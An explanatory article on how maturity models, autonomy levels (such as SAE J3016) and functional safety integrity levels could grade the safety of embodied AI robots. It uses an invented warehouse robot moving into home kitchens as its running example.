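# Maturity models for the safety of embodied AI: what levels of autonomy and assurance would need to measure

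## What is a maturity model, and what could one grade in a robot?

A maturity model is an ordered set of stages, each with criteria that an organisation or a system must meet before an assessor places it there. The format spread through software engineering in the early 1990s as a way for large customers to compare suppliers, and people have since written maturity models for hospitals, cybersecurity teams and much else. Several groups now propose staged levels for the safety of robots and other machines that run on AI. A single number would be very convenient for buyers, insurers and safety inspectors, who usually cannot look inside a robot's software. But the numbered scales already in use grade very different things, and some have little to do with safety.

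### A robot, and the words for its safety

Embodied AI is an AI system that senses, decides and acts through a physical body such as a robot, vehicle or drone. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on a panel at the annual congress of the engineering society SAE International, defines it more roughly for non-engineers as AI that can do something physical. Different pieces of software normally interpret the sensor data (perception), pick an action (planning), turn the action into movement (control) and check for faults (monitoring).

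Engineers once wrote most of this by hand, but they now train more and more of it on data. A controller whose behaviour comes from such training is called a learned controller. In some recent robots, a single trained model turns camera images and a spoken instruction into joint movements. Li and colleagues see the industry moving towards such end-to-end designs, which they say need more testing after development because people find it harder to work out why the model acted as it did.

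An invented warehouse robot with wheels and two arms will make the vocabulary concrete. When someone says "two boxes of filters from the bottom shelf", its learned controller drives it to the shelf and picks the boxes while people work a metre or two away. It has done this at a handful of sites for two years without seriously hurting anyone. Its maker now wants to sell it for home kitchens.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the swinging arm, a carton that slips from the gripper, or the battery. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The maker can reduce risk with protective measures, such as a cap on arm speed, a bumper that cuts power to the wheels, or a painted lane that keeps people out of the robot's path. The risk that remains is called residual risk. It never reaches zero for a machine that moves heavy things near people, so somebody has to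 decide how much is acceptable.

That decision holds only for certain conditions. A system's operating domain is the stated conditions under which it should work. For the warehouse robot, these might be a dry level floor, even lighting, cartons below a certain weight, and adults who have had a safety briefing. A kitchen has wet tiles, boiling water, knives and perhaps a toddler. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and assurance bodies said about autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. Participants saw defining the operating domain and its boundaries completely and correctly as a challenge. They also expected problems when someone gives a robot tasks beyond its original safety limits, as the maker of the warehouse robot intends to do.

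Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, here acceptable safety. The justification matters because an outsider will want to see the reasoning, even if two years in warehouses without incident have made the maker confident. That reasoning usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the regulators wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback, meaning what the system or a person does when normal operation cannot safely continue.

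### How a maturity model works

A maturity model needs ordered stages, criteria for entering each stage, an assessor who judges whether the criteria are met, and a rule for combining those judgements into one number. Designers tend to give a lot of attention to the names of the stages and very little to the rule, although the rule can decide the result. Suppose an assessor scores a robot from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and it gets 3 on four of them and 0 on the fifth, its emergency stop. The average is 2.4, which rounds to level 2, but a rule that takes the lowest score puts the robot at level 0.

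The best-known maturity model is the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which came out of Carnegie Mellon University and which many US government contracts require of suppliers. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* describes the current maturity levels. At level 0, work may or may not get finished. At level 1, it gets finished, but often late and over budget; IEEE's *Capability maturity model* attributes success at this stage to individual heroics. At level 2, the organisation plans and controls each project, and at level 3, it has common standards across projects. At level 4, it manages by measured targets, and at level 5, it keeps improving from a stable base.

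CMMI also rates individual practice areas, giving each a *capability level* from 0 to 3. A *maturity level* covers a predefined set of areas and builds on the levels below it. The combining rule is therefore close to the lowest-score rule, because excellent project planning does not make up for a gap elsewhere in the set. The ratings also expire. CIO Wiki's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI)* describes a full "Benchmark" appraisal, which smaller "Sustainment" appraisals can extend by two years at a time. After three consecutive Sustainment appraisals, the organisation must repeat the full appraisal. A robot maker that retrains its controller every month would need to consider more carefully when a rating should expire.

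CMMI grades how an organisation works, so a company at maturity level 5 can still build a dangerous product on time and within budget. Whether high ratings correlate with better software is a separate, empirical question.

NASA's nine technology readiness levels, or TRLs, which date back to the 1970s, grade a technology instead. At TRL 1 someone has observed the basic principles, at TRL 4 a component works in the laboratory, at TRL 6 a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at TRL 9 the finished system has done its job on a real mission. The criteria get harder by getting more realistic, which is a sound approach for robots too. NASA's engineers also lower a proven part's level when a new mission puts it in a different environment, and a strict reader would do the same for the warehouse robot when it moves to a kitchen. But the scale doesn't include a failure rate, so a system can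 reach TRL 9 without anyone estimating how often it would fail over a thousand further missions.

### Four things a level could grade

CMMI and the TRLs already differ in their object, and for a robot there are at least four candidates. A level could grade what the machine can do, or how little human help it needs, as SAE's driving levels do for cars. It could grade how disciplined the maker is. Or it could grade how strong the evidence is that the machine is acceptably safe. (The integrity levels for machinery and cars, known as SIL, PL and ASIL, have a narrower object, the dependability of a single safety function such as a protective stop.)

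A robot's capability, its autonomy and the evidence for its safety often do not increase together, though people expect them to and so treat them as one. A surgical robot that a surgeon steers from a console can do extremely fine work but has almost no autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner runs by itself for an hour but can do only one thing, and its autonomy is not a worry because it is light, slow and a few centimetres high. A welding arm behind an interlocked fence repeats one motion all day, yet the case for its safety may be the strongest of the three, because the fence keeps people away and anyone can check it.

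New products are the most likely to show ability without matching evidence that they are safe. Li and colleagues report that many embodied AI systems do well in controlled demonstrations and then struggle in live operation, where lighting, sensor placement, maintenance and users' habits all differ. In one of their examples, a model trained on simulated images at 1080p resolution will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Their panel wanted makers to treat readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a successful prototype. The white paper draws on practitioners' pooled experience and gives no failure counts, but its account fits how robots reach the market. A demonstration that a robot can do a task at least once is not enough to support a safety claim, which has to cover all the occasions on which the robot might go wrong.

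The maker's discipline is no substitute for evidence about the robot either. A well-run manufacturer may launch a robot that has never worked outside its own test hall. A robot from a chaotic start-up may be harmless, but nobody, including the start-up, could show that it is.

A maturity level based on evidence has to grade how well that evidence supports the claim that a robot's residual risk is acceptable in a stated operating domain. Strong evidence alone is not enough, because thorough testing can also show almost conclusively that a robot is dangerous. The claim has to name the domain because otherwise a grade earned in a warehouse would also apply in a kitchen, where the robot hasn't been tested.

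### Stages and thresholds

Some numbered safety scales are not maturity models. The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began as triggers for safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

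A stage in a maturity model is something a supplier wants to reach and will advertise. Crossing a capability threshold, by contrast, means that a system has become more dangerous and that its developer must provide more protection. A robot scheme could use such thresholds too, for example by requiring force limits once a robot's arms are strong enough to break a bone. "Level 3" would then mean that the robot is more dangerous, but a buyer used to maturity models would take it as a sign of quality.

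The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the company has since moved away from levels. In October 2024 it narrowed "ASL", which had also covered the models themselves, to mean only groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it stopped defining the tests for the next level in advance, reasoning that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. The rewrite of February 2026 went further, and Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps its approach. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections on its existing models, such as its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. For future capabilities, it no longer prescribes controls by level, which it had found "overly rigid". Instead, it pairs each threshold with the safety argument a developer should be able to make. The promise to pause has also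 become conditional. Anthropic will delay development as needed in some cases, including when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic concedes that, with this flexibility, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its reasoning probably applies only partly to robots. Anthropic gave up fixed lists because it could not foresee which controls untried capabilities would require. Engineers have known for decades how to limit the speed and force of a robot arm that could crush someone. The learned controller is new, though, and a prescribed list of controls for it may well prove as hard to write as it was for Anthropic.

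It can also be hard to judge whether a threshold has been met. In Version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, or be expected to double, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. In February, in its running log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier form of this threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the document accompanying its newest model, dated one day earlier, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerned the company's overall pace and the document concerned a single model.

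The same episode shows that a very small difference can determine whether a result reaches a cut-off. Anthropic's public risk report of August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the unredacted version, used the company's own figures to calculate a factor of 1.97, which is practically the same as 2 but still below the cut-off. A staged scale for robots will have a cut-off like this between each level and the next.

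Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released under two names, with stricter safeguards for the general public and looser ones for vetted users. The capability finding applies to both releases, but their protections differ. The robot's maker likewise has one machine and two groups of users, and the group in the kitchen has had no vetting or training.

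### "Level 3" on the box

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot earned a "Level 3" label for its use in the warehouse and prints that label on the box of the kitchen version. How much of the label still applies depends on what it graded.

| What the label graded | In the warehouse | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot can do | Picks nearly all the cartons on its list | Unknown for wet plates, hot pans and knives |
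| How little help it needs | A trained supervisor steps in a few times per shift | The same software, with no supervisor in the room |
| How disciplined the maker is | Good records, controlled software updates | The same |
| How strong the evidence of safety is | Two years of operation near briefed adults | Almost none that applies |

Only the grade for the maker's discipline carries over to robots unchanged, and it is the least directly related to whether a robot's arm will hurt a child. The number 3 also means something different on each scale. On SAE's scale, Level 3 means that the car drives itself in some conditions and a person must take over when prompted. CMMI maturity level 3 means that the company has common standards, TRL 3 means little more than a proof of concept in a laboratory, and ASL-3 refers to safeguards around a model that could help someone make a weapon. A family would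 therefore learn very little about the risk in its own kitchen from a robot marked "Level 3". What would an assessor have to measure for the label to tell them more?

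## What do levels of autonomy tell us about safety?

A level of autonomy grades how much of a task a machine does without a person, and who takes over when it cannot continue. The best-known scale is the one for cars, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and known by its document number, J3016. SAE first published it in 2014 and wrote the current edition jointly with the standards body ISO. A revision has been under way since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. People who design scales for robots have borrowed heavily from J3016, sometimes including the names of the levels.

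### How the SAE levels work

J3016 divides the dynamic driving task between a person and a machine. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic, such as steering, braking, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Engineers find object and event detection and response (OEDR) the hardest part to automate. An example of OEDR is noticing a cyclist, judging what she is about to do, and reacting in time.

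J3016 calls the conditions a driving feature is designed for, such as dry motorways below a certain speed, its operational design domain. If the car breaks down, or drives into fog that is outside this domain, there are two possible fallbacks. Either a person carries on driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as one on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

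| SAE level | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system share | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when prompted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

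The job of the person in the driver's seat changes most between SAE Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, she must watch the road the whole time, even if the car lets her take her hands off the wheel. At Level 3, she may look away but must stay "receptive" to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having listened for it. After the request, the car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

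At Level 4 the system has to manage its own fallback every time. A feature that can pull over where there is a hard shoulder, but needs a person on a bridge without one, stays at Level 3. Level 5 removes the limit on the domain, so the car can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. (There is some leeway. A car that can handle every road in the US but stops at the Canadian border for legal reasons still counts as Level 5.)

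A level of autonomy applies to a feature, not a whole car. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which of them the driver has switched on.

The person may also be in an office miles away. In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explains the 2021 rules for this case. Suppose a driverless car gets stuck behind a double-parked van and calls its operations centre. If someone there steers it round with a joystick, the car is Level 3. If she sends it instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4. Two fleets that call for help equally often can therefore have different levels.

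### Roles without a safety threshold

Nothing in the table limits how often the system may crash. SAE International says that J3016 imposes no requirements, and it warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of a particular level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, not by measurement, and SAE considers it impossible in practice to specify a set of tests that would verify the assignment.

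This has some odd results. A Level 3 user who falls asleep at the wheel is still formally responsible for fallback. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is already classified as Level 4, even if a test driver still has to take the wheel at times. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it is on a road it cannot handle.

SAE also defines the level numbers as names for categories, not as a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards the level because it acts only for a moment, so a car with excellent emergency braking and no other automation is Level 0. If two companies ran Level 4 shuttles on the same campus, and one company's shuttles hit pedestrians a thousand times as often as the other's, both would still be Level 4.

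Regulators who want a safety threshold have to write it separately from the autonomy levels. China did this in August 2026, when its industry ministry released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). According to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, the standard applies to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027. The system must be as safe as an attentive, competent driver, and outside certifiers will check it on test tracks, on public roads and in simulation. Level 3 cars must also be able to hand control to the driver. The level thus determines which duties apply, while the safety benchmark is set separately. This division is sensible, but someone still has to define "attentive and competent" numerically.

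### What the robot scales vary

Driving is a single task that almost every adult understands. A robot may do dozens of tasks, so the designer of an autonomy scale for robots has to decide what should increase from one level to the next.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the earliest well-known scale of autonomy in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe who makes a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The scale doesn't account for the consequences of a decision, so a machine that moves a carton and one that moves a patient can both be at level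 7. The survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a later framework in which each task can have its own level.

A newer ten-step list, the Levels of Robot Autonomy, runs from manual control to full automation. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists "supervisory control" ninth, so a robot can be one step from the top while its safety still depends on a person paying attention.

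A working group led by NIST, the US standards institute, developed ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) in the 2000s. ALFUS covers more of the situation by scoring how difficult the mission is, how difficult the environment is, and how independent the robot is from people. A robot that mows a flat lawn by itself is very independent, but its mission and environment are easy. Together, the three scores describe the robot quite well. Averaging them into one number loses most of that information, because the lawnmower could then get the same score as a rescue robot that needs constant help in a collapsed building.

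Surgical robotics has a scale much closer to SAE's. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed it in *Science Robotics* in 2017, with levels from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 2 the robot does a specific task that the surgeon hands over, at level 3 it proposes plans and the surgeon picks one, and at level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. Few surgical robots have reached the upper levels. In 2024, Audrey Lee and colleagues applied a similar scale to the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared from 2015 to 2023, and put 86% of them at level 1, robot assistance.

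Recent schemes for humanoids and general robots mostly grade ability. *A Survey* (2025), which reviews how robots learn from simulators, combines autonomy, task difficulty, adaptability and social skill in a single IR-L grade. The top grade, IR-L4, requires full autonomy, innovation, "universal flexibility" and advanced social intelligence. The scheme has no obvious place for a robot that works alone all day and has no social skills. A 2025 Chinese industry standard for humanoids defines five levels of intelligence based on perception, decision-making, execution and interaction. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, labels the stages of its technical roadmap G1 to G5, from hand-programmed routines towards general-purpose intelligence. A robot could rise through any of these schemes while hurting people more often, since it would be stronger, faster and active in more places.

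*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, is more useful for safety because it grades autonomy and human contact separately. Autonomy runs from A0 (remote control by a person) to A5 (open autonomy). Contact runs from C0 (none) through C1 (working near people) and C2 (physical assistance) to C3 (clinical procedures). The contact class limits how much autonomy a robot may have. A robot that physically assists people is limited to A2, with live supervision, and a clinical robot to A1. *ARC* currently allows no robot to operate at A5, on the grounds that the available evidence cannot support operation without supervision or limits. If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its permission, the permission is suspended and the robot automatically drops one autonomy level.

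### The warehouse robot on two scales

The warehouse robot receives an order, chooses a route and a grip, picks the boxes and reports back. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale that is about level 7 of 10, because the robot acts without asking and then informs a person. Under *ARC* it would probably be A2, supervised task autonomy, because a trained supervisor is on hand, and contact class C1, because people work nearby. The robot looks rather autonomous on the first scale and rather dependent on the second because Sheridan and Verplank's level depends on who chooses the next action, while the A2 rating depends on how the whole task is supervised.

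In the kitchen, the same software chooses actions in the same way, so the robot stays at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But nobody in the house is supervising it, so it cannot stay at A2, and the maker would have to justify A3 or higher. If the family then asks the robot to help a grandmother out of her chair, the contact class rises to C2, which again caps the robot at A2 and requires a live supervisor. Under *ARC* the maker could not sell that function for unsupervised use, though the robot would still be at level 7.

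### The case for autonomy levels

Levels of autonomy give people in different fields a common vocabulary. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that critics of SAE J3016 couldn't have their arguments without its terms. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with seven European experts and a review of media and manuals to study how people use the SAE levels. It found that carmakers use them to set rough goals for new models, and that policymakers use them to explain the technology and begin drafting rules. Both groups refer to specific features instead when they need precision.

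Levels can also make responsibility clear, but this gives carmakers a reason to stay just below Level 3. SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal, yet the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to remove its own from the updated S-Class and EQS. Cost and weak demand also contributed. The equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Both companies are now selling more capable Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible.

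### Koopman's criticisms

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on automated vehicle safety for more than 25 years, thinks the levels are a poor basis for safety rules. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he grants that J3016 is not presented as a safety standard, but argues that a car that meets only its requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. For example, a Level 2 feature designed for motorways can meet J3016 even if drivers can switch it on in a town.

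Koopman worries most about the driver's attention. In posts from 2022 and 2024, including *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he argues that people stop paying attention once a machine takes over the steering, and that this gets worse as the machine improves. A driver will stay alert if the system makes a mistake every ten minutes, but will be looking at her phone if it makes one every few months. Total safety could therefore fall as the automation gets better. Koopman illustrates this with a conceptual graph rather than measurements, so the fall remains a plausible hypothesis, and we don't know where safety would be lowest or how low it would get.

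Supervising is also a different skill from driving. A driver turning left across traffic waits until the road is clear and then presses the accelerator. A supervisor has to guess whether the car has detected an oncoming truck, and she may find out only when the car starts to turn. Koopman objects to blaming her if they crash, because blame does not make anyone react faster. He would prefer the categories proposed in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2021), which are based on who is responsible for driving and for safety.

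Wendling replies that J3016 is an engineering convention for people who take the time to read it, and that the public can use a simplified version. This answers the complaint about the document itself, but it doesn't help with legislators who copy the levels into safety law or with marketing departments, who are Koopman's main worry. Kim and colleagues accept much of the criticism but concede that nobody has an obviously better taxonomy. They suggest describing a system's abilities and operating domain separately from the person's duties, whereas J3016 merges them into one number. The argument for separating them is even stronger for robots, whose tasks vary much more.

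### Labels that misled buyers

Product labels can blur the distinctions between SAE levels. Suppliers use "Level 2+" for advanced Level 2 systems, and S&P Global treats it as an ordinary product category, but SAE does not recognise the term. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that "there are no in-betweens", because the driver either has to keep watching the road or doesn't. Koopman knows that SAE forbids the term but wants legislators to define it as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at junctions or take slip roads, and to regulate it together with Level 3. A buyer who sees the plus sign may well think that she has to watch the road a little less, although her duty to watch is the same as at Level 2.

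Survey evidence suggests that such misunderstandings are common. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market. Other research they review found that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" instead of "assist", and that four out of ten cars in one comparison used the word "pilot" for Level 2 functions. The owner's manuals they examined, for systems including Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, do not give the SAE level, which is supposed to explain the driver's role.

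In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for Level 2 features, which need a driver's constant attention. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and gave the company time to correct it before its licence to sell cars would be suspended. Tesla had assigned the correct SAE level, but the department could still find the marketing deceptive because the names suggested a higher one.

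### How well people work as the fallback

SAE Level 3 relies on a person to take over within seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested this in 2017 with 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car, travelling at 70 mph on a motorway. In some runs the drivers watched the road, and in others they read. When prompted to take over, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, typically about 4.5 seconds when watching and 6 when reading. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and 800 metres in the longest. No crash was imminent, so the slowest drivers may have taken their time. Even so, a car that allows ten seconds would depend on a response time that not every driver in the study met.

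In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. People took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something that required their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The last finding is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because a volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen soon, while a car owner may go months without a request. Takeover time also doesn't measure how long a driver needs to understand the traffic, and someone can grab the wheel quickly and steer the wrong way.

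Wendling concludes that a Level 3 car must deal with every urgent situation itself and hand over only when there is time. Koopman goes further and wants the car to stay safe until the driver is ready, which may take 10 or 30 seconds, and sometimes longer. He admits that such a car comes close to Level 4.

A Level 4 fleet doesn't need anyone to react in seconds, but it may still need many people. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that remote assistants helped its cars 2 to 4% of the time. The company had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Take the less favourable end of both ranges, with 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time. The assistant is needed for 0.8 cars on average, which sounds manageable. But if the requests are independent of one another, the chance that two or more cars need help at the same moment is

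$$1 - 0.96^{20} - 20 \times 0.04 \times 0.96^{19} \approx 0.19.$$

At least one car would therefore be waiting almost a fifth of the time unless the assistants shared their work across a larger fleet.

Sharing works only if the requests are independent. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights at once. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them asked a person to confirm first. Waymo said that the sudden rush of requests created a backlog and that waiting cars added to the congestion. Stopping at a junction is relatively safe for a car, but it can delay an ambulance behind it.

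The industry has begun to treat remote assistance as a job that needs qualifications. In August 2026 the AVSC (2026), a consortium of carmakers and technology companies run under SAE, published a best practice for training remote assistants. It covers initial and refresher training, tests after training, performance measurement, the assistants' well-being and the design of their screens.

### What to measure about a supervisor

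If the warehouse robot rolls at 1.5 metres per second and its supervisor needs six seconds to react, the robot will travel nine metres before she responds. The nearest worker is a metre or two away, so she cannot prevent a collision. The robot has to stop by itself and ask for help afterwards. A scheme should not count the supervisor as a safety measure in that situation.

She can still help with slower problems, such as a badly stacked pallet or a blocked exit, but a level has to include her performance as well as the robot's for those problems. An assessor would need to measure how long she takes from the alert to the correct action after hours in which nothing has happened. The slowest one in a hundred responses matters more than the average. If the robot depends on her to notice faults that it does not report, the assessor should plant such faults during ordinary shifts and count how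 many she misses. J3016 distinguishes receptivity to an alarm from active monitoring, and good results on one are not evidence of good results on the other.

The grade should also include the number of robots per supervisor and the longest wait when several of them stop at once. A result from one supervisor with three robots will not hold for one with thirty. The supervisor's training and working hours are also conditions of the grade. If she goes home and nobody replaces her, the robot should lose the level that depended on her, much as *ARC* lowers a robot's autonomy when its conditions lapse. In the kitchen, the only person available to supervise may be a parent who is busy cooking when the robot asks for help, and no test in the warehouse has measured how quickly that parent will respond.

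## How do industrial and automotive safety levels measure risk?

If the supervisor needs six seconds to react, the warehouse robot has to stop its own arm before it hits a person, and someone has to decide how dependable that stop must be. Engineers in factories, chemical plants and railways have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, and they call the discipline functional safety. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway (Lundteigen, 2026), defines it as the safety that active systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts achieve by responding to hazardous situations. The definition covers a light beam that stops a press when a hand interrupts the beam, but not a steel fence, which is passive, although the fence may protect people better.

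The general standard, IEC 61508, came out in 1998 after a long argument about software. Safety circuits used simple relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers distrusted the controllers because a software fault could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Machine builders can use its offshoot IEC 62061, which also uses SILs, or the older ISO 13849, which uses performance levels (PL). Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

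### From a hazard to a safety function

An engineer who follows the machinery standards first writes down the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will operate, who will be nearby, and how people are likely to misuse it. She then lists the hazards in every phase of its life, including cleaning and repairs, and estimates each risk as if the machine had no protection. If a risk is too high, she must first try to remove the hazard by design, for example by making a robot arm lighter, then try safeguards, and only then warnings and training. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, allows warnings to replace technical protection only in exceptional cases.

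If a safeguard relies on a control system, the engineer defines a safety function for it. The function runs from a sensor, through some logic, to a motor or brake. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the insurers' summary of the current machinery standard, lists what the function's specification must contain, including its trigger, the reaction, the time allowed, the operating modes in which it must work, what happens if the power fails, and when the machine may restart. Power failure matters because an arm without power may sink onto whoever is underneath it.

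Whether a safety function passes can depend on how it is defined. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, opening a guard door stops five motors. If the safety function includes all five, their failure rates add up and the total may be too high. But if only two of the motors can hurt someone standing at that door, the function can include just those two, and the same machine may pass. This is legitimate because the other three pose no danger to that person, but a buyer needs to read the definition to know what the level means.

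### The bands

The engineer assigns each safety function a required level and later shows that the finished design achieves it. For functions that must act about once a year or more, the standards use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, so a fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily does not count.

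The SIL bands below are from Lundteigen, and the PL bands are from Hauke and colleagues. Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. The last column converts the upper limit into years of continuous running.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | No SIL | PL a | 1 year |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b | 11 years |
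| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | No PL | 11,400 years |

Railway signalling uses SIL 4, but the machinery standards stop at SIL 3 and PL e. For functions that act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, IEC 61508 measures the probability of failure each time the function has to act. At SIL 2 this is between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The robot's stop has to act many times a shift, so the hourly bands apply.

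A failure every 1,140 years can still matter for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, and their stops are at the weak end of PL e, the fleet will have about two dangerous failures every five years. A failed stop can injure someone only when it is needed, which in a busy aisle will probably be within minutes.

Engineers normally calculate these rates from data on components, because they can't observe a single stop function for a thousand years. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a circular saw that loses power when someone opens its door. A contactor (a heavy-duty switch) cuts the power, and 10% of contactors of this type fail dangerously within two million operations. If someone opens the door once a day, the contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is about 55,000 years. If someone opens it every minute for 16 hours a day, the figure is 57 years.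 The difference comes entirely from how often people open the door. The failure rate of a robot's stop function will likewise depend on how crowded its aisle is.

### What the standards require beyond the rate

For each level, ISO 13849 requires a suitable architecture, meaning how the parts are arranged, as well as a low enough calculated failure rate. It allows five categories of architecture. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the safety function. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels, and the function survives a single fault. In Category 4, it must also survive faults that accumulate undetected. In the simplified method that Lundteigen describes, only Category 4 can reach PL e.

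Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. ISO 13849 calls coverage from 60% to 90% low, from 90% to 99% medium, and 99% or more high. A detected failure is harmless only if the robot reacts to the test result in time, usually by stopping.

A second channel doesn't help if the same event disables both. A voltage spike, a spilled bucket of water or a shared software bug could each do this, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. Lundteigen gives a simple formula for two channels, either of which can stop the machine:

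$$\text{PFH} = \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\,T + \beta\lambda$$

Here λ is the hourly rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel, T is the number of hours between inspections, and β is the share of failures that affect both channels at once. Suppose λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and someone inspects the system once a year. One channel alone is in the SIL 1 band. Two independent channels would have a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, in the SIL 3 band. But if only 5% of failures affect both channels, the rate rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, in the SIL 2 band. Those shared failures make up three quarters of the rate. A third identical channel would barely help, because the same events would disable it too.

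Some faults, such as an error in the specification or a bug in the code, are in every copy of a product from the start. Engineers call the failures they cause systematic. A bug causes a failure every time the right conditions occur, rather than at a steady rate like a worn contact, so averaging it into a rate per hour makes little sense. The standards try to prevent such faults by regulating how people develop the system, through written specifications, reviews, tests and control of later changes. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 also requires a functional safety plan setting out who does what at each step.

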